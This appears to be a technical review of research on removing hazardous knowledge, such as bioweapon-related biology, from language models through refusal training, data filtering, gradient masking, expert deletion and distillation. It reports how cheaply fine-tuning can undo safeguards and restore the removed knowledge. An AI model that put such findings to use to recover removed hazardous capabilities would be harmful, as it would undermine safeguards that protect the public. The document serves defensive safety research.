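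The theorem assumes the model learned from all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, and models often remember recent material better than old, which works against the predicted effect. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption its main theoretical limitation.

They tested the idea on models with between 0.5 billion and 13 billion parameters. In one experiment, they saved three versions of a model at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained later versions to imitate earlier ones and vice versa. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

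In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models to write positive film reviews or to give safe answers, then trained them on a smaller amount of the opposite material. The models with the most positive or safe training lost that behavior fastest at first, but the decline then slowed. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

These experiments measured tone and safety, so they show how easily a behavior can revert but don't show which facts the model kept. The theorem doesn't show this either, because γ₁ is an average over all the pretraining data, and a model could lose a rare fact with almost no effect on that average. The argument also depends on the relative sizes of the datasets, not on a measured number of bits per parameter.

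### When a refusal looks like ignorance

Refusals can make a model appear to know much less than it does. Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes test obscure facts, and a refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on them, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth of the seven tiers of obscurity, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%.

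On Li's fitted line, a gap of 21.5 percentage points corresponds to more than a 20-fold difference in size, so taking the scores literally would mean that Anthropic had replaced its model with a far smaller one. Li thinks most of the gap probably comes from refusals, but acknowledges that the older model's correct answers don't prove that the newer model knows the same facts. The two may differ in other ways, and the older model was more willing to guess.

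Comparing two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoids the first problem. The model scored 11 points lower with step-by-step reasoning on than with it off, and Li attributes such drops largely to more frequent refusals. Both modes use the same weights, so the stored facts can't have changed.

These questions are harmless, and the refusals include replies such as "I don't know." A model may give that reply because its developer trained it not to bluff, rather than to withhold dangerous information. But either kind of refusal hides whether the model knows the answer.

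### What refusals can still prevent

A safeguard can be useful without erasing any knowledge, as long as the model stays on its developer's servers and users receive only its answers. Refusals also work well alongside monitoring. If a model refuses ninety-nine of a hundred dangerous requests, the developer may notice those refusals and close the user's account.

Keeping the knowledge in the model can be an advantage. Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge, whereas a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can, in principle, answer a student's question about viruses and still decline to help with a weapon. If the model refuses too much or too little, further training can correct this without teaching it the subject again.

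This case for refusals is weaker when a model's weights are published. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, but they warn that cheap ways of reversing safety training would shift the balance toward attackers. They consider cleaning the pretraining data an effective but expensive precaution.

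## How does a model that never learned the knowledge compare?

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen material from a model's data before training. Researchers can use a filtered model as a baseline for judging unlearning. If unlearning has removed a subject from a model's weights, further training should affect that model in much the same way as it affects a model that was never trained on the subject.

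A model trained on filtered data is an imperfect baseline, because filtering removes documents rather than knowledge. The model can still learn the knowledge from text the filter missed, or infer it from the remaining text. Each comparison also requires training at least two models from scratch, which few academic groups can afford at a realistic size.

### Filtering whole documents

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their full filter has two stages. The first keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. This check takes little computation, and about 92% of the pretraining documents pass it. The second stage sends the rest to a small language model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary text, and discards those that score above a threshold. Running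 this classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

Only part of one model's data went through the second stage, the classifier. For the first 500 billion tokens, filtering removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the total, from the data for both main filtered models. The last 50 billion tokens contained more specialist and instructional text. For one model, filtering again removed every flagged document, about 9% of the documents in this portion. For the other, it removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejected, about 5%.

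The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. When the filtered models had to evaluate each answer separately, without the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering also lowered their scores when all four options were provided. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text, lowered those scores slightly more. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss from filtering on tests of unrelated knowledge, reading and common sense, but they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

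The difference between filtering and circuit breaking became much clearer with further training. Training on ordinary text unrelated to biology soon undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Such text can't teach the answers, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge in their weights, while the filtered models had no comparable knowledge to recover.

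O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models directly on text about the filtered subject. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Lack of space can't explain this resistance. If text contains less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, as Allen-Zhu and Li guess, 300 million tokens contain under 160 million bits, about 1% of what a model of this size can hold at 2 bits per parameter. A more likely explanation is that models need many exposures to store a fact, and the filtered models started with almost none of the relevant knowledge.

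In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted that much training.

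### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

To test how well their models could use information supplied in a prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a nonexpert without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not.

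The two safeguards therefore cover different weaknesses, and models with both resisted several kinds of attack better than models with either one. But no combination of safeguards worked when O'Brien and colleagues trained a model further and also gave it the relevant passage.

Filtering can achieve less as models increasingly search the web, because a search tool can supply within seconds what the model's weights lack. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model may add little. That seems right for looking up a single fact, but less so for a task that requires finding and combining many documents.

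This ability can even be useful in a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer could train one filtered model and give it access to a restricted database only when trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, are using it.

### Filtering token by token

Even a strict document filter leaves scraps of relevant text in the documents it keeps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) mentions an early example, in which GPT-2 picked up some basic French from a few French sentences quoted in its English training documents.

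Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while still letting them learn biology, which is closely related. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model could read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In a stricter version, they also replaced each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never saw the original.

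In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. This makes sense, since a document filter has to discard a whole article to remove one medical paragraph.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C ÷ C₀

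C is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown (C/C₀) was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with the stricter form of token filtering, so an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power.

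The figure of 7,000 is probably rough. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model used less than a thousand times the computing power of the smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown would then correspond to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the study, and the estimate would have required extending the fitted line beyond the data.

Other tests support the general conclusion. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no effect on more distant subjects. The token-filtered models' answers to ordinary health questions were much less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's. Some answers repeated one word over and over, while others were mostly coherent but entirely false.

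Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn when to refuse medical questions without knowing medicine. After the same refusal training, the model trained with the stricter token filter refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions. The model filtered by document did much worse, refusing general questions almost as often as medical ones.

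Refusal may be easy for filtered models to learn because they only have to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Results from simple probes of the models' internal signals fit this explanation. The probes distinguished medical text from other text nearly as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model can therefore recognize a subject it knows very little about.

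Token filtering also held up better when Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with the stricter token filter needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU to match the unfiltered model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

That is a much smaller advantage for document filtering than the factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, filters and measures of success, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The document filter in *Deep Ignorance* probably left less of its subject behind than the medical one did, because medicine comes up in all kinds of everyday writing and *Deep Ignorance* deliberately removed more text than necessary.

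### What remains without the documents

How much a model lacks after filtering depends on how much the missing subject differs from the rest of the data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two million simple children's stories, sorted by topic. A model trained without the stories about deadlines and time limits predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model did 65% of the way through training, which is a slowdown factor of only about 1.5.

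The model had never trained on stories about deadlines, but they use the same words and plots as other stories. General knowledge of stories supplies most of what is needed to handle them, so it would be strange to describe the remaining ability as hidden knowledge of deadlines.

Medicine has far more vocabulary and facts of its own, which helps explain why filtering had such a large effect there. Dangerous knowledge probably falls between these cases. Filtering should work best on specialized facts that appear in few documents and worst on skills that a model can build from general science or programming.

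O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from behavior. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those projects, filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge.

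### Does filtering work better in larger models?

So far, the evidence suggests that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow, even though larger models might be better at filling the gaps it leaves. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown increased with model size. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that, as size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed topics but stayed small on the others.

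Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. In models ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, filtering out one broad category of proteins hurt performance on that category more as the models grew. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

In the protein study, filtered models got better at the category missing from their data as they grew, but unfiltered models improved faster, so the gap grew. A capacity estimate wouldn't have predicted the growing gap, because the filtered and unfiltered models of each size had the same number of parameters and differed only in their data.

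However, when Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered protein models on the missing material, performance returned almost entirely within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the roughly 315 billion used in pretraining. The recovered models did slightly worse on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard when someone has the relevant data. They find it encouraging, though, that their models did not readily make up for the missing data with other data, because this means controlling access to the relevant data could help.

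The studies differ on how model size affects the amount of training needed for relearning. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training as a share of pretraining. In the protein study, this share grew with size. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, since they learn more from each training step. But the larger models also started further behind their unfiltered counterparts, and this outweighed their faster learning.

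Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies calculated the share. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, but Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. If every model needed the same number of tokens to relearn a subject, the share would stay constant with model size in the first study and fall in the second.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the absolute numbers differ too. *DETER* repeated much of Rathi and Radford's experiment, removing medical knowledge. The table shows how many tokens of medical text, in thousands, each filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

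| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 million | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

With document filtering, the largest model needed slightly fewer tokens than the smallest, although it had nine times as many parameters. In the protein study, larger models needed more tokens than smaller ones. The results may differ because of the material or the type of model, but neither study establishes the cause. The protein study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and the *DETER* experiments also used a single pretraining run per model.

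### What relearning speed measures

The numbers in the table are surprisingly small. The largest document-filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, or roughly 0.0005% of its pretraining data. That is about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. Nobody could learn medicine from so little text, which might suggest that the model already knew it.

A simpler explanation is that matching the unfiltered model on this test didn't require learning much medicine. The test measures how well a model predicts medical research papers. A model that learns how such papers are usually worded will predict all of them better, whether or not it learns the facts they contain. The filtered models could learn this wording during their further training, which the unfiltered model didn't receive. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by giving the original model the same further training before they calculate a recovery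 rate.

The document filter also missed some medical text, and the models knew a good deal of biology. Both would have helped them relearn medicine quickly, but only what they learned from the missed text would count as medical knowledge already in the weights.

The last column of the table also makes it harder to use relearning speed as a measure of stored knowledge. The models in that column trained on the same filtered data, but after every 50 steps they also took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed. The largest one needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up as the model with document filtering alone, even though it had been trained on medical text that the other filtered models had not.

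If slow relearning meant that a model had stored less, a model that had seen this text would have to know less medicine than one that had not. That is possible, since gradient ascent may have erased what the model learned from documents the filter missed. Gradient ascent may also have arranged the model's internal signals in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. *DETER* does not establish which explanation is correct, but it shows that a method can slow relearning a great deal without completely excluding the subject from training.

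Scores can also rise without a model learning anything true. O'Brien and colleagues produced a large set of biology texts with false information, hoping that training on them would make the real facts harder for a model to learn. The texts gave no convincing benefit beyond filtering. Filtered models trained further on them often scored higher on WMDP's biology questions. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

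Relearning speed is more informative when researchers compare models that differ in only one respect, as Lee and colleagues did with their bilingual model. That model relearned Korean faster, which was good evidence that something remained in its weights. Slow relearning would have been weaker evidence that nothing remained, since a model can relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to what it has stored.

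Whether performance improves suddenly or gradually may also be more revealing than the total amount of training needed. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the model unlearned with RMU started out worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, then improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved more gradually. In Donoway and colleagues' terms, the sudden improvement looks more like eliciting knowledge and the gradual improvement more like teaching it, though neither pattern proves which happened.

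The split test avoids much of this ambiguity because it checks facts that the further training doesn't contain. If the facts are independent, a filtered model should fail that test no matter how quickly it learns from the facts it is given.

### What developers report about filtering

Several developers say they filter the data for models whose weights they publish. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) states that OpenAI removed harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge," with filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that training the released model on about half as much biology data "did not have a substantial effect" on its performance in biology.

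Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. Its safety policies cover many harms, including hate speech and instructions for dangerous activities, so it is unclear how much of the filtering targeted technical knowledge about weapons.

Anthropic has published more about the effects of filtering, though only for experimental models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the paper describes as a relative reduction of 33%.

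The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to lose, so the experiment is weak evidence about how filtering would work in a much more capable model. The classifier that did best on sample documents made the filter less effective when the researchers added it as a second check, perhaps because the samples were written by AI models and differed from real web text. The researchers did not measure how much of the lost knowledge would return with further training, and left that to future work.

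Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason why it is safe to publish a model's weights, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the protein study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). But Thinking Machines, which has released two open-weight models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that it is still researching whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence.

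Outsiders have little basis to judge how well filtering has worked in commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by several leading developers in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies avoid detailing their pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

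## Can knowledge be removed by deleting parameters or by training a fresh network?

A developer who filters pretraining data has to find the unwanted documents in advance and gets only one version of the model from each training run. Two newer approaches let a developer train on everything first. In one, training confines a subject to a small set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. In the other, the developer trains a new network to imitate an unlearned model, starting with none of that model's weights or only a damaged copy of them.

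### Confining a subject to a few parameters

In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. For each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. To confine knowledge, researchers block some of these adjustments. Leaving out the refinements of modern training, the change to a weight w becomes

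Δw = −η · m · g

where g is the gradient for that weight and η is the learning rate. The factor m is 1 if the current text may change that weight and 0 if it may not.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in a slightly different form, blocking the gradient as it passes back through the network rather than at each weight. They trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and added neurons to some of its layers. They tried to confine what the model learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands to the added neurons, which they deleted after training.

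When every such story had a label, the model resisted relearning only about as well as one unlearned with RMU, and less well than one trained on filtered data, after correcting for general damage to the model. It also got worse at the other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text whose learning had been redirected.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved on this with selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Based on the model's dimensions, these contain about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the total.

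Text labeled as biology passed through the whole network but could change only the set-aside parameters. For a tenth of the other text, Shilov and colleagues switched those parameters off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers zeroed the set-aside parameters.

They then trained the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did. The table compares it with two filtered models and one unlearned with RMU. The last three columns show how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to match each finished model as it was before any relearning.

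| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Loss in biology | Loss in related subjects | Loss in general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | not given | not given | not given |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | 95% | 7% | 10% gain |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million | 96% | 67% | 15% gain |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 99% | 38% | 5% to 6% |

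The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject took two-thirds as much biology text as the original training. The filtered models gained general knowledge because Shilov and colleagues replaced the removed text with more text on other subjects.

A model with less general knowledge might also relearn more slowly. To control for this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the model filtered for biology alone. However, its error fell faster at first than the filtered model's, and they suggest that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

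The model was too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so these results measure how well it predicts biology articles, not whether it can answer questions about them. Biology also made up a far larger share of the text than hazardous material probably would in a real training set.

### Text that the labels miss

If a filter misses a document, that document trains the whole model, but with confinement, much of what the model learns from such a document may still end up in the parameters that the developer deletes.

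Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. They call the ratio of these two numbers leakage:

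leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Leakage is 100% by definition for filtering, but with masking it stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text had no label. Leakage under masking was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Masked models learned English more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, the masked model predicted English about as well as a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

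Cloud and colleagues call the likely explanation "absorption". Training on labeled examples builds useful features in the set-aside parameters. Those features then help the model predict similar unlabeled text, which leaves less error for the other parameters to correct. In one experiment, they confined the learning of the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal signals. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not confined the learning of those words to it.

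Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. Unlabeled Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the set-aside parameters than English text did. In the other parameters, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, which seems hard to reconcile with so little leakage. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

Confining text to particular neurons can also help preserve it. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) assigned passages to their own rarely active neurons. In ordinary training, a model repeatedly learned and forgot a memorized passage. With the rarely active neurons, the passage stayed stored, presumably because training on other text seldom changed them. Confinement makes the text easier to delete later, but a model published with those neurons intact would retain it unusually well.

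### A removable module for each subject

Roland and colleagues extended confinement to several subjects at once. Each feed-forward layer in their models has a large core, which is always on, and a small module for each restricted subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and sometimes also trains the rest of the network, so this method doesn't keep the subject entirely out of the shared weights.

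The main model had 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a harmless stand-in for specialized code. Switching off a module had about the same effect as training on filtered data. Filtering would have taken five times as much computing power to produce five versions, one with none of these subjects and one with each. Several modules also worked well when switched on together, so four modules can give 16 versions of the model from a single training run.

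The modular model's advantage over filtering was largest when labels were missing. With only half of the training data labeled, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did as well as one 60% of the way through. The modular model still kept a good deal of ability, so absorption only partly makes up for poor labels.

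The modular models resisted relearning about as well as filtered ones and much better than a model unlearned after training. However, each relearning attempt used only about half a million tokens per subject, just over 1% of what the 800-million-parameter model was trained on for that subject in pretraining. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that someone with far more data should expect to recover part of the ability.

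At all sizes up to 5 billion parameters, the modular models stayed close to the filtered ones. Resistance to relearning grew with size, partly because the test used the same amount of relearning text for every model, although larger models had trained on more text. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

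### Moving knowledge out of a model that already has it

These methods must be in place from the start of pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to confine knowledge in three already trained mixture-of-experts models, each with tens of billions of parameters. In these models, a router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, process each token.

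Jin and colleagues identified the experts used more for text on a hazardous subject than for general text. They added copies of these experts to each layer and weakened the originals. In further training, they let hazardous text change only the new experts and ran general text without them. They also trained the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. Then they deleted the new experts and applied a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

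The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data without the life-science portions.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Deletion only | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deletion and RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
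| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Deletion and RMU, then fine-tuning with the new experts put back and deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deletion alone left most of the knowledge in place. The new experts still mattered. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score, and putting the new experts back into the treated Qwen3.5 raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. But the new experts began as copies, and what they hold may also remain elsewhere in the model. Jin and colleagues say some knowledge stays in the original experts and in parts of the network that the relocation never changes.

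They emphasize the last row, where the scores after fine-tuning are lowest. In that row, a developer fine-tunes the complete model, and the new experts absorb much of what it learns about the subject. The developer then deletes those experts just before release. People who download the published model don't have the new experts, so their situation is closer to the row above, where accuracy returned to between 56% and 65%.

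That recovery is strong evidence that the weights still held some of the knowledge, because the fine-tuning data left out the life sciences and the same training changed the untreated models' scores by only about a point. Deletion still limited the recovery, since models treated with RMU alone returned to between 71% and 81%. In cybersecurity, accuracy after deletion, RMU and fine-tuning was about 36% in all three models, compared with 51% to 59% originally.

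Deletion and RMU together lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 6 points in the biology experiments. Most of the loss was on biology and health questions, which suggests that the method also removed harmless knowledge close to its target.

### Training a fresh network

A developer can also leave the old weights behind. In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to reproduce the next-token probabilities of an existing model, the teacher. For each token, training minimizes

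D = Σᵥ p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to a possible next token v, and q(v) is the student's. D is zero when the two agree on every token.

For their bilingual model, Lee and colleagues used a teacher that had never seen Korean. A developer who needs unlearning usually has no such teacher, so the researchers also tried an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and started the student from random weights.

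In tests of three unlearning methods, the students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The pattern was the same for models that had unlearned multiplication and division but were meant to keep addition and subtraction.

The outcome depended on the teacher. In arithmetic, the weakest student came from a teacher unlearned with RMU. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones. A better teacher, which had learned to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers to unwanted problems, solved 1.3% of the unwanted problems and 80% of the wanted ones.

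Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the model's weights after unlearning, N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, and α and β set the amount of damage. The weights stay the same if α is 0, and nothing of the old network is left if α and β are both 1. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one until it has regained nearly all of the abilities we want it to keep.

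More damage generally made the model more resistant to relearning, but it also took more training to repair. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. Even 60% of the computing power used for pretraining would be a lot for a leading model, but many developers already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and unlearning the teacher first would add little computation.

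The evidence on dangerous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP. The method slowed relearning, but MMLU scores were about 4.9% lower on average, and other methods balanced forgetting and general ability similarly well. They suspect the model had too little training to repair the damage, since the imitation stage used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining.

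In that experiment, α was 0.25 and β was 0, so the damage shrank every weight by a quarter. Shrinking destroys no information, apart from rounding errors, because dividing the weights by 0.75 recovers the originals. Any removal must have happened during the training that followed.

Adding noise does destroy information, but perhaps less than one would expect. If the old weights and the noise N have the same typical size, the information about each old weight that survives the damage is at most

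½ log₂(1 + ((1 − α)/(αβ))²)

Lee and colleagues' main comparisons on Korean and arithmetic used an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, which gives about 2.75 bits per weight, more than the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored. Much of the old content could therefore still be recoverable in principle after the damage, and the relearning results show only that it had become harder to use.

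### What a fresh network can inherit

A student with random starting weights can learn about the old model's knowledge only from the training text and the teacher's predictions. If Y is the answer to some question, X the text and P the teacher's predictions on it, then

I(θ_new; Y) ≤ I(X, P; Y)

This is a stronger basis for removal than a low test score, because information that affects neither the text nor the predictions can't reach the student. But P includes a probability for every possible next token at every position, so it can carry a lot of information, some of it in small differences that no test of the teacher's answers would reveal.

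Research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, suggests this is a real possibility. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on its teacher's probabilities partly acquired the teacher's ability to predict a set of four numbers. A student trained only on the tokens the teacher produced learned the answer format but did no better than always guessing the average. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, so random starting weights may not prevent transfer.

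Neither study tested an unlearned teacher, and a preference contains far less information than a body of technical facts. Lee and colleagues' student models relearned Korean slowly, which suggests that little knowledge of it passed from the teacher. Still, a developer who distills an unlearned model should test the student for the unwanted knowledge instead of assuming that the new weights don't contain it.

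### Deleted storage, not lack of space

None of these methods removes knowledge by using up the model's capacity. Lee and colleagues' student models lacked Korean because their training supplied little information about it. They had room for it, since they had as many parameters as their teachers, and they could learn it when given Korean text.

The Wikipedia model also had plenty of spare capacity. If its 137 million tokens of biology held 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, as Allen-Zhu and Li guess, that would be about 70 million bits. The 250 million parameters left after deletion could hold about 500 million bits at 2 bits each. Biology was largely missing from them because training had blocked most of the updates that would have stored it there.

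Capacity may matter more for the version meant to keep the subject. At 2 bits each, the 4.2 million set-aside parameters could hold only about 8 million bits, far less than the estimated 70 million. Before deletion, the complete model was weak at biology, and an ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less computing power. When Shilov and colleagues set aside four times as many feed-forward units and let biology text change some of the shared weights, the figure fell to 30%. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much of the weakness came from limited capacity.
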